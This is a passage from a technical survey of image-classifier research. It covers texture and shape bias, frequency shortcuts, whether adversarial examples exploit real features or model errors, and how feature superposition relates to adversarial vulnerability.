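Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that the score can also mislead. A network that names the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% gets the same shape score, 80%, as one that names them in 80% and 20%. Kim and colleagues made 6,000 new images that show either a shape or a texture alone, and measured how highly a network ranks the correct label among all its labels. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, an ordinary ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the old pictures. Kim and colleagues chose ten categories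 that are easy to recognise by shape and ten that are easy to recognise by texture, so the lack of preference may partly reflect that choice.

### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue in each of 800 ordinary photographs, rather than making cues conflict, and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted shape by cutting the picture into a grid of squares and shuffling them. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the overall outline, while a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up parts such as a wheel or an ear. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to grey. Twenty people classified the same photographs using written category names instead of icons.

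The table shows accuracy after each change as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Smoothed texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
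| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The ResNet-50 with basic training relied far more on local shape than on texture. Modern training methods nearly halved the drop in performance from the 6 × 6 shuffle, and CLIP's results were close to people's.

The smoothing filter weakens texture but doesn't remove it. In a check on ImageNet photographs, a nearly identical filter left about half of the original texture by the researchers' measures, so the 79.5% probably understates the network's dependence on texture. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between squares, which could confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape. Some modern training methods cut up or cover parts of images, which may have prepared networks trained that way for the shuffled pictures.

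The cue-conflict test measures which cue determines the answer when two cues disagree, while suppression measures how much accuracy depends on having a cue. The two can give opposite results for the same classifier. Suppose a classifier computes

score = 2 × texture + 1 × shape,

where each cue is +1 if it indicates a cat and −1 if it indicates an elephant. A positive score means "cat". On a cat with elephant skin, the score is −2 + 1 = −1, so the classifier follows the texture, as it does on every conflicting picture. If someone removes the texture from an ordinary photograph of a cat, the score is 0 + 1 = 1, which is still correct. The classifier always prefers texture but never needs it. Both groups' measurements can therefore be right.

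Reliance on texture also depends on the task. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on aerial and satellite images, where fields and housing look like repeated patterns, and found that weakening the texture substantially reduced performance. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour.

### Vision-language models

Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, tested vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and reply in words. Given the original cue-conflict pictures and a list of the 16 categories, the models chose the shape in 52.9% to 73.8% of their decisions, well above ResNet-50's 22% but below the 96% for people. Changing the wording of the question moved the figure as low as 49% or as high as 72%.

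Training with language may shift networks towards shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that ordinary image networks still mostly classified images by texture on a small cue-conflict dataset, while networks trained with language guidance relied on texture much less.

Newer models differ in how much they rely on coarse or fine detail. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) combined the lowest 15% of image frequencies from one photograph with the higher frequencies from another. People named the object in the low frequencies 79.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for InternVL3.5-8B, 55.8% for Qwen3.5-9B and 44.1% for Gemma-4-12B, so Gemma slightly favoured fine detail. Telling the models to use the low or the high frequencies had a limited effect, and none of the models tested followed the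 instruction in more than 68% of its answers. Adding a few trained inputs to the part of the model that processes images worked better, and left the model's own weights unchanged.

### Filtering out high frequencies

Texture overlaps with high-frequency detail, but it can also be coarse. The folds in an elephant's skin, for example, can be many pixels wide. Even so, Subramanian and colleagues measured the band of frequencies in which noise impairs a network and found that the band's width and position correlate strongly with the network's preference for shape over texture.

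Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, tested whether networks depend on the mix of image frequencies in their training data. They made two altered versions of CIFAR-10. One kept only frequencies up to 11 cycles per image, out of a possible 16 in each direction. The other removed a random 10% of the wave patterns, the same ones from every image. People could still easily recognise the objects in both. The table gives the error rates of a 200-layer network.

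| Training images | Errors on originals | Errors on low-frequency images | Errors on randomly filtered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Low-frequency | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Randomly filtered | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

A network trained on the original images made more than four times as many errors when the finest detail was missing. That detail was not necessary for the task, since a network trained without it did almost as well on the originals. Increasing the depth from 92 to 200 layers only narrowed the gap between the best and worst test sets from 20.2 to 18.2 percentage points.

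Jo and Bengio concluded that CNNs tend to learn surface statistics instead of abstract concepts. They doubted that training on all three versions of the images fixed this, since the network might only have adapted to those particular filters. The errors show that networks depend on a familiar mix of frequencies, but they don't show that the networks used fine detail to choose labels, because removing any part of the input could disrupt a network's calculations.

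### Classifying from nearly invisible detail

*High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) gives more direct evidence that networks can use fine detail. The researchers split CIFAR-10 images into a low-frequency part, up to 12 cycles, and a high-frequency part above that. To people, the low-frequency part looks almost the same as the original, while the high-frequency part looks nearly blank. In eight examples, a ResNet-18 classified the original and the high-frequency part correctly but misclassified the low-frequency part.

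The researchers selected these eight images to illustrate the effect, and their other results show that coarse content usually matters more. A network trained only on the low-frequency parts of images classified 75.2% of complete test images correctly. One trained only on the high-frequency parts classified 98% of its training images correctly but scored 10.0% on complete images, no better than guessing. This test puts the second network at a disadvantage, because complete images look very different from its training data.

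In ordinary training, the network also learned coarse content early. After one pass through the data, it could already classify about 40% of the training images using only frequencies up to 4 cycles. When the researchers shuffled the labels, so that no visible content predicted them, this preference disappeared. They suggest that networks learn coarse content first because people assign the labels based on what they can see. Lin, Gao and Sang (2022), in *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification*, likewise found that networks use high frequencies much less than low and middle ones.

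### Frequency shortcuts

A frequency shortcut is a small set of image frequencies that is enough for a network to recognise a class. *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023) reports that, on artificial datasets with class differences in various frequency bands, networks first learned the most distinctive frequencies, whether low or high. Larger networks and data augmentation did not fully prevent such shortcuts.

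*Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio, 2025) presents a search fast enough for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The search divides image frequencies into large blocks and tries many random selections of 60% of the blocks. It keeps the selections from which the network best recognises a given class, then repeats the process within them using smaller blocks. After six rounds, about 5% of the frequencies remain (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047).

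For most classes, such a small set was not enough. The most extreme exception was "window screen". A ResNet-18 recognised 66% of the complete window-screen images, but 94% of the same images when they contained only the selected frequencies. These percentages cover only images of window screens, so they don't rule out that the filter makes other objects look like window screens too.

Frequency shortcuts mostly corresponded to textures, and whether they helped depended on the test images. Classes with shortcuts had higher accuracy than the others on ordinary photographs and on photographs with added noise, blur or weather effects, all of which largely preserve texture. They had lower accuracy on cartoons, paintings and other artistic versions. They had higher accuracy under a single-step adversarial attack, but this is limited evidence of robustness because the attack is weak.

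A network can use these shortcuts and still learn other features. Of the networks tested, CCT, a transformer with convolutional layers, was the most prone to using shortcuts. It was about as accurate as a ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet images (80.6% against 80.1%) but more accurate on the distorted ones (57.7% against 48.9%).

A coarse shortcut can also keep a network from using texture when the task depends on it. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, trained networks on images of fabrics, tissue samples and types of ground, among others. The networks based most of their decisions on a few of the lowest frequencies, which carry shading and camera effects. Removing these frequencies from both training and test images improved accuracy by up to 10% on new images of the same kind, and by up to 40% when a fog effect was added to the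 test images. The same change raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.6%.

### A simple function that uses only fine detail

*Spectral Bias in Practice* (2021) confirms that modern image classifiers have a spectral bias. This bias concerns function frequency, not image frequency, so it doesn't imply that classifiers prefer coarse image content. A numerical version of the checkerboard classifier from the first section illustrates the difference.

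Take photographs of 100 × 100 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1. In one class, someone adds a faint checkerboard that raises and lowers alternate pixels by 0.02, or about five of the usual 256 brightness levels. In the other class, they subtract the same checkerboard. The classifier adds up the pixels with alternating signs:

f(x) = s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + s₁₀₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀₀, where each sᵢ is +1 or −1.

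Each of the 10,000 pixels contributes +0.02 in the first class and −0.02 in the second, so the checkerboard adds +200 or −200 to the total. The rest of the photograph contributes little, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness but enter the total with opposite signs, and so nearly cancel. Independent noise with a typical size of 0.05 per pixel would change the total by only about 0.05 × √10,000 = 5.

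This classifier is linear, depends on a single input direction, and can have small weights. Dividing the total by 200 gives scores of +1 and −1 with weights of only 0.005. Yet the classifier uses only the highest frequency the image can hold, 50 cycles across.

Gradient descent would find this classifier quickly. As in the earlier two-weight example, the first step from zero weights is proportional to the average of y·x. If the photographs are otherwise alike in both classes, everything except the checkerboard averages out over enough examples, so the first step is proportional to the checkerboard.

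A coarse cue of the same strength could be much less useful. Suppose the classes instead differ by 0.02 in overall brightness, again up for one and down for the other. Adding up the pixels gives the same +200 or −200, but the overall brightness of photographs also varies for many other reasons. A typical variation of 0.1 would change the total by 1,000 and hide the cue. The two classifiers are equally simple functions, so which works better depends on the images.

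The distinction also affects how researchers measure simplicity. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* defines simplicity bias as the share of a network's sensitivity that comes from low image frequencies. The checkerboard classifier is linear, but it would score zero on that measure.

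## Do adversarial examples exploit real patterns in the data or mistakes in the model?

An attacker can reverse the checkerboard classifier's answer by shifting each pixel by slightly more than 0.02. The classifier made no mistake in learning the checkerboard, which predicts the label on new images too. Attacks on ordinary networks might also reverse faint patterns that really do predict the label, or they might exploit errors that are particular to one network and have no basis in the data. Researchers have found both kinds, and making a network simpler affects them differently.

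### How small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* starts from a linear model. Suppose that, like the checkerboard classifier, it has 10,000 weights of +1 or −1, one for each pixel. An attacker adds 0.01 to each pixel whose weight is +1 and subtracts 0.01 from each pixel whose weight is −1. Every change raises the output by 0.01, so together they raise it by 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. If the changes have random signs, most cancel, and the output typically moves by only 0.01 × √10,000 = 1.

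Changing every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts a linear model's output by εmn, where n is the number of pixels and m is the average size of a weight. The attack's ℓ∞ size stays ε regardless of the number of pixels, but its effect grows with n.

The experiments in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* fit this calculation. A linear classifier trained to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% when the attack could change each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range. A non-linear network misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits. Training it on digits with random noise of the same size only reduced this to 86.2%, while training it on attacked digits reduced it to 17.9%.

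Extreme non-linearity is therefore not necessary for adversarial examples. It is less certain that real networks fail because they are nearly linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its attacked version lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the output bends more often along the attack direction than along a random one. The output can still rise steadily if the bends are slight, so the calculation may hold approximately. But it does not explain why training produces weights that an attacker can exploit, and it does not fully explain why an attack designed for one network often fools another, sometimes into giving the same wrong label. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that this transfer is hard to reconcile with the idea that each network has its own quirks.

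### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks are vulnerable because they learn patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change can reverse. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1:

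- A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero.
- It is robustly useful if the average is still above zero after an attacker has chosen, for each image, the δ within the budget that makes y·f(x + δ) as small as possible.
- It is useful but non-robust if the first average is above zero and the second is below zero.

The checkerboard filter, scaled to give +1 and −1, has an average y·f of 1. The filter is robust to an attack of 0.01 per pixel, which lowers this average to 0.5, but not to an attack of 0.03, which lowers it to −0.5. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, robust or not.

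### Removing non-robust features from the data

Nobody can list all the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues edited the training images with the help of trained networks. To build a "robust" version of CIFAR-10, they took an adversarially trained network and treated the values in its last hidden layer as the features it uses. For each training image x, they then did the following:

1. Choose another training image at random as a starting point.
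2. Adjust its pixels by gradient descent until the network's last-layer values nearly match those for x.
3. Give the result the label of x.

The features that the robust network uses are now correlated with the label. Most other features come from the random starting image and are unrelated to the label. As a control, the researchers built a second dataset in the same way, using an ordinary network. They then trained new networks on each dataset, without attacks during training, and tested them on the original test images.

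| Training | Clean images | Attacked, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Attacked, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, control dataset | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |

Changing only the data made an ordinary network partly robust, so the architecture and gradient descent can't fully explain the vulnerability. But the gain is limited. When Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and attacked with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the network trained on the robust dataset scored 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one.

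### Learning from images with the wrong labels

The second experiment tests whether non-robust features are useful on their own. For each CIFAR-10 image, Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class, used PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 to make an ordinary network predict that class, and labelled the altered image with it. To a person, the altered images look like normal pictures with wrong labels. They trained a new network on only these images and tested it on clean images with the correct labels.

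With randomly chosen targets, the new network classified 63.3% of the clean images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, the target for each class was the next class on the list, so every dog image was labeled "frog". A network that learned from the visible shapes would label every clean dog image "frog". The new network still gave the correct label for 43.7% of clean images, and the shifted label for only 16.2%.

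The pictures labelled "frog" showed dogs, so only the faint change that PGD had added could teach a network to recognise real frogs. That change must have contained a pattern that also occurs in clean photographs of frogs. When the changes came from an adversarially trained network instead, the new network scored 5.8% on the correct labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, because it had learned the shapes.

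Random targets give weaker evidence than shifted ones. An attack towards "frog" can also make the picture very slightly more frog-like in ways that people could see if the change were larger. A network can learn from this small signal because the rest of the visible content is unrelated to a random label. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear classifier that could use only robust features. Its accuracy on clean images was 23.5% after training on the random-target data, but only 6.8%, worse than guessing, after training on the shifted data. The 43.7% accuracy from shifted targets is therefore more convincing, though Crawford and colleagues got 33.4% when they repeated that experiment.

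*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that the effect does not require adversarial attacks. A network can learn to classify clean images from unaltered pictures that are all mislabeled, if the wrong labels are another model's errors. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, see this as the same phenomenon. A model that associates green backgrounds with frogs will label some horses in fields "frog", and a second network can learn the association from those mistakes. The association helps on new photographs only because frogs often appear against green.

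### Why attacks transfer

If several networks learn the same non-robust feature, an attack that reverses it should fool them all. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five architectures. They trained each one on the shifted-label images, made with a ResNet-50, and measured its accuracy on clean images. The architectures that scored higher were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples when trained normally. Similarly, the same attack fooled all of Shah and colleagues' networks because they had learned the same simple feature.

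Adversarial examples do not always transfer well between models, though. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that plain PGD attacks transferred only weakly between ordinary classifiers, but more strongly between adversarially trained classifiers with different architectures. Ordinary networks may share fewer non-robust features than the theory suggests.

### Attacks that contain no useful pattern

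Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, set out to build adversarial examples that work on one network only. In addition to the target network f, Nakkiran trained ten others of the same design from different random starts. The attack then minimises

L(f, x + δ, t) + average over the ten networks of L(fᵢ, x + δ, y),

where t is the wrong label and y the correct one. The first term pushes the target network towards the wrong answer, while the second keeps the other ten on the right one. Any pattern that all the networks use would raise the second term, so the attack has to avoid such patterns.

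With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the attack fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary PGD transferred 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment with both attacks.

| Attack used to make the training images | Correct label on clean images | Shifted label on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 2.5% | 75.9% |

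The second network learned to match the visible shapes to the wrong labels, because the altered pixels contained nothing else it could use. So adversarial examples can also exploit mistakes in the model, and an attacker can find such an example for almost any image.

A second example shows how such accidents can arise. Each image is almost entirely white (every pixel near +1) or almost entirely black (near −1), with random noise of up to 0.1 per pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule is robust to any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 such images misclassified almost all test images after a change of only 0.01 per pixel. Two white images differ by at most 0.2 in any pixel, so a network that fits a wrongly labelled white image must change its answer within that small distance of the correctly labelled ones. The network was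 still robust after a single pass through the data, before it had fitted the wrong labels.

Engstrom and colleagues accept both results. They say they meant only that many adversarial examples come from features, not all, so removing the accidents would still leave many adversarial examples. They also note that the attacks that failed to transfer were the ones from which a new network learned nothing useful, as their explanation of transfer predicts.

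### How often attacks use each kind

Crawford and colleagues estimated how much adversarial examples exploit real patterns and how much they exploit mistakes in the model. For each network they attacked, they trained four more from different random starts and measured how far the four networks' average prediction moved between the original and the attacked image. They divided this by the typical difference in prediction between clean images of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the other networks' predictions also shift to the new class, which suggests a shared feature, while a score near 0 suggests an accident of the attacked network.

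For an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, 64.3% of successful attacks scored below 0.1 at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, 39.6% at 3/255, and 0.2% at the standard 8/255. Very small attacks therefore rely largely on accidents, while PGD at larger budgets almost always changes features that other networks use. The accidents are also fragile. Cropping, rotating or recolouring the images, as in training, restored the correct label for about 86% of those made with Nakkiran's method, but for fewer than 5% of ordinary PGD examples.

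The method counts a pattern as a feature only if other networks respond to it, so it would count a real pattern that only one of the five networks had learned as an accident. The shares are therefore approximate.

### Other ways of learning from the same images

All these networks learned from labelled images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features are also useful to networks that learn without labels. They built robust and non-robust datasets as Ilyas and colleagues had, and trained networks on each using three methods that need no labels. Contrastive learning teaches a network to recognise two altered versions of a picture as the same picture. Masked image modelling teaches it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion teaches it to remove added noise. They then trained a linear classifier on the features each network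 had learned, and compared its accuracy with the accuracy achieved when the same method was used on the original images.

On CIFAR-10, the robust dataset gave at least 79% of the original accuracy with every learning method. The non-robust dataset worked well for supervised learning, but gave only 43% of the original accuracy with contrastive learning and 31% with the worst method. Adversarial attacks transferred well between different architectures trained on labels, but poorly between learning methods, even when the architecture was the same.

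Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one learning method and not "real" features. The first claim has good support, but the second doesn't follow. A pattern can exist in photographs and predict their labels without helping much to fill in a hidden patch, where large areas of colour matter far more. Contrastive learning also alters each picture during training, which could destroy a faint pattern before the network learns it. Their results therefore show limits to where the patterns are useful, but don't contradict the finding that the patterns help to predict labels on clean images.

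### Whether such patterns are errors

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, thinks the choice between real signal and random noise leaves out a third possibility, the artefact. An artefact carries information, but the instrument or method of observation helps to create it. A lens flare in a photograph shows where the sun is, although there was no such streak of light in the scene. For some months, Buckner got a migraine aura when he cycled through a German forest where sunlight flickered between the trees. During that time the aura perfectly predicted that he was in the forest, although it was not a property of the forest.

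A pattern can be real even if people cannot see it. Some birds, for example, have an extra type of colour receptor and can see markings that look uniformly dark to people. Buckner connects this to a puzzle of Nelson Goodman's. Every emerald seen so far is green, but it is also "grue", meaning green before some future date and blue afterwards. Past emeralds fit both descriptions equally well, so something else must explain why people expect emeralds to be green after that date. W. V. Quine answered that evolution shaped people's sense of similarity. A network has no such history, and may generalise successfully from properties that people would never consider.

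Buckner suggests that a feature is less likely to be an artefact if very different methods all find it, and if changing it has predictable effects on the thing under study. Non-robust features only partly meet the first condition, because they reappear across random starts and architectures but mostly not across the learning methods that Li and colleagues tried.

Whether using such a feature counts as an error also depends on what the network is for. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which mostly avoid non-robust features. On one set of tissue images, the ordinary network was more accurate on new images similar to the training images (88.6% against 76.1%), but much less accurate on images with added noise, blur and other distortions (24.9% against 45.8%). A laboratory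 whose images always resemble the training images might reasonably prefer the ordinary network.

Buckner goes further and suggests that there is usually no fact of the matter about what an adversarial image depicts. That may be true of patterns that a computer generates from scratch. It is less convincing for a photograph of a panda with faint speckle added, because there was a panda in front of the camera. A model that labels this photograph "gibbon" is wrong, even if the pattern it used is good evidence of a gibbon in unaltered photographs.

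### What follows for simplicity

If attacks exploit real patterns, a very simple classifier can be vulnerable. Ilyas and colleagues analyse two classes with bell-shaped distributions, and a version with two measurements shows the effect. The first measurement averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance:

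score = 1 × (first measurement) + 40 × (second measurement).

The classifier that uses both measurements is right 98.7% of the time. For a typical member of the first class, its score is 1 + 4 = 5, and an ℓ2 change of 0.125, almost entirely in the second measurement, brings the score to zero. A classifier that uses only the first measurement resists changes of up to 1 on a typical example, but its accuracy is 84.1%. The vulnerable classifier is linear and fits no noise, so a preference for fewer linear pieces or lower function frequency doesn't count against it. A penalty on squared weights discourages the weight of 40, but it has much less effect on a pattern spread across thousands of pixels, which a network can detect with a tiny weight on each.

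If attacks exploit accidents of an overly flexible fit, simplicity should help, as it did when Nakkiran stopped training early on the black and white images. Crawford and colleagues tested both possibilities with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains a network to keep its loss low even when its weights change slightly. This favours functions that do not depend on precisely matched weights. At an attack budget of 1/255, SAM removed many of the accidents. Robust accuracy rose from 66.5% to 79.1%, and the share of successful attacks that looked like accidents fell from 64.3% to 27.8%. At 5/255, robust accuracy was 0.7% with or without SAM. SAM also left the non-robust features that networks share as easy to reverse as before. The average ℓ2 change needed to alter them was 0.38 with or without SAM, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training.

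Simplicity could also do harm by enlarging the region of image space that a network confidently assigns to a class. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and adjusted it until a network classified it with at least 90% confidence as, for instance, a cat. By their main measure, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of one class vary in about 10. A region that extends in so many directions is likely to pass close to any given image. Across 18 networks, those with smaller regions were more robust. A simple function can easily produce such large regions, because if it depends on only a few input directions, images can vary in all the others without changing class.

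The geometry alone does not explain why such small attacks work. In Salvatore and colleagues' simplified model, filling the whole space reduces the squared distance from a random point to the region from about 500 to about 50. That is still an ℓ2 distance of about 7, or 14 times the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation limit of 0.5.

Research on label noise also suggests that simplicity can both help and hurt robustness. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) found that fitting wrong labels makes networks vulnerable, which is a reason to prevent an overly flexible fit. But removing the wrong labels was not enough to make the networks robust. Sanyal and colleagues suggest that ordinary training favours simple boundaries between classes, which may be less robust than the more complex boundaries they observed after adversarial training.

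## Can the way a network stores and combines features make it vulnerable?

A network's vulnerability depends on both the patterns in its data and how it represents them. A layer that stores more features than it has dimensions must let some of them overlap, so small changes to many features can add up to a large change in one. Networks can also become vulnerable by averaging several features in a single unit, and gradient descent can favour this even when a much more robust solution exists.

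### Three features in two dimensions

Researchers who study the inner workings of networks often describe a layer's activity h as a sum of features,

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …,

where vᵢ is a fixed direction for feature i and aᵢ is the strength of that feature in the current input. The next layer can read feature j by taking the dot product of h with vⱼ. If every direction has length 1, the reading is

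vⱼ·h = aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ) over all other features i.

The first term is the feature's own strength and the rest is interference. Interference disappears if all the directions are at right angles, but a layer with m dimensions has room for only m such directions. A layer can store more than m features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

Two dimensions can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart, so that the dot product of any two is −0.5. When only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU turns the negative readings into zeros, which gives exactly the right result. When features 1 and 2 are both present, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each feature appears at half its strength. Superposition therefore works well when features are sparse, meaning that few occur in the same input. A unit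 can also subtract a small constant from its reading to remove weak positive interference.

An attacker can create combinations of features that ordinary inputs never contain. Suppose the attacker may change each strength by up to 0.05 and wants to raise the reading of feature 3. Raising feature 3 itself adds 0.05, and lowering the other two adds 0.025 each, so the reading rises by 0.1. With more features, interference can account for most of the effect. If 100 other features each overlap with the target by 0.1, the attacker can shift the reading by

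0.05 + 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.55,

which is 11 times as much as without overlap.

The gain from overlap is smaller when the limit is on the ℓ2 size of the change. If n feature directions are spread evenly over m dimensions, an attack of a given size can move a linear reading √(n/m) times as far as it could without overlap. The factor is about 1.2 for three features in two dimensions and 2.2 for 100 features in 20.

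### Controlling superposition in a small network

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested this mechanism in a small network that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022. The network takes a list of 100 feature strengths, compresses it into 20 dimensions, and must then reconstruct all 100. Because the researchers choose the features, they can measure superposition directly, as the number of features stored per dimension.

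Rare features seldom interfere with each other, so a network benefits from storing more of them. Gorton and Lewis therefore controlled superposition by varying how often features appeared. They trained 30 networks, ranging from one where every feature was present in every input to one where each was present 10% of the time. They then attacked each network with changes whose ℓ2 norm was 10% of the average input's and measured the reconstruction error.

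Vulnerability increased with superposition. For a second type of attack, which targeted one feature at a time, the correlation between vulnerability and superposition was about 0.99. Vulnerability to the first type dipped when the networks arranged their features in opposite pairs, because each feature then interferes with only one other and the ReLU removes the interference.

Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs used to test the network, which makes the comparison less controlled. Adversarial training avoids this problem because the researchers can compare networks trained on equally sparse data. Adversarially trained networks stored fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable. They were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, which suggests the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

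*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) examined which features an adversarially trained network drops. In this version of the task, 30 features were strong, with values up to 6, and 70 were weak, with values up to 0.2. At all four sparsity levels tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features. At the two sparsest levels, the ordinary network stored all 100 features.

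Elimadi equates the weak features with the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues, but they are only loosely similar. The network reconstructs its input rather than predicting labels, so a feature cannot be useful for classification. The attacks also had an ℓ2 size of roughly 1, several times the largest value of a weak feature. Dropping a feature that small and easy to overwrite does the network little harm. Adversarial training reduced superposition but did not eliminate it, because the remaining 30 features still outnumbered the 20 dimensions.

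### Predicting attacks from the overlaps

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) studied classification instead of reconstruction. In their artificial task, each input contains numbers that count as evidence for different classes, and the correct label is the class with the largest total. A linear network compresses the input x into a few dimensions, h = Ex, and gives each class c the score w_c·h.

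To turn class s into class t, an attacker must raise the score of t relative to that of s. A change δ raises the difference by (w_t − w_s)·Eδ. For a fixed ℓ2 size, this is largest when

δ is proportional to Eᵀ(w_t − w_s).

In the trained networks, evidence for class c entered h roughly along the direction w_c, so the attacker's best change to that evidence is proportional to w_c·(w_t − w_s). If the classes overlap, the attacker should also change the evidence for classes other than s and t.

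The researchers compared this prediction with the changes that PGD found, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10, and 0.92 for 90 in 30. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because in a linear network the predicted direction is the gradient of the score difference, which PGD would follow with or without superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also note in their review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that the formula alone does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

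Changing the number of dimensions provides better evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles. In 1,000 attempts, no attack then changed the network's answer without also changing the correct one. Robust accuracy fell as more classes shared each dimension:

| Size of the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
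|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The number of classes alone cannot explain this pattern. The network with ten classes in five dimensions had 87.2% robust accuracy, while the one with six classes in two dimensions had 31.0%.

Overlaps may also explain why attacks transfer between networks. Rotating all of a network's internal directions together leaves their dot products unchanged, so the best attack on the input stays the same. Two networks with the same pattern of overlaps should therefore be vulnerable to the same attacks. Stevinson and colleagues tested this by changing which features tended to occur together in the training data. When the features were unrelated, networks trained from different random starts arranged their classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the data linked the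 classes in pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours often occurred together, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements and 98% transferred.

### Vision transformers with a narrow layer

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, which apply the architecture of language models to patches of an image. They inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores and measured how each attack changed the scores of classes other than its source and target. For example, an attack that changed the model's classification from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse".

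Overlaps between the class directions predicted these side effects well when the layer was narrow. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. Strong weight decay had a similar effect without a narrow layer.

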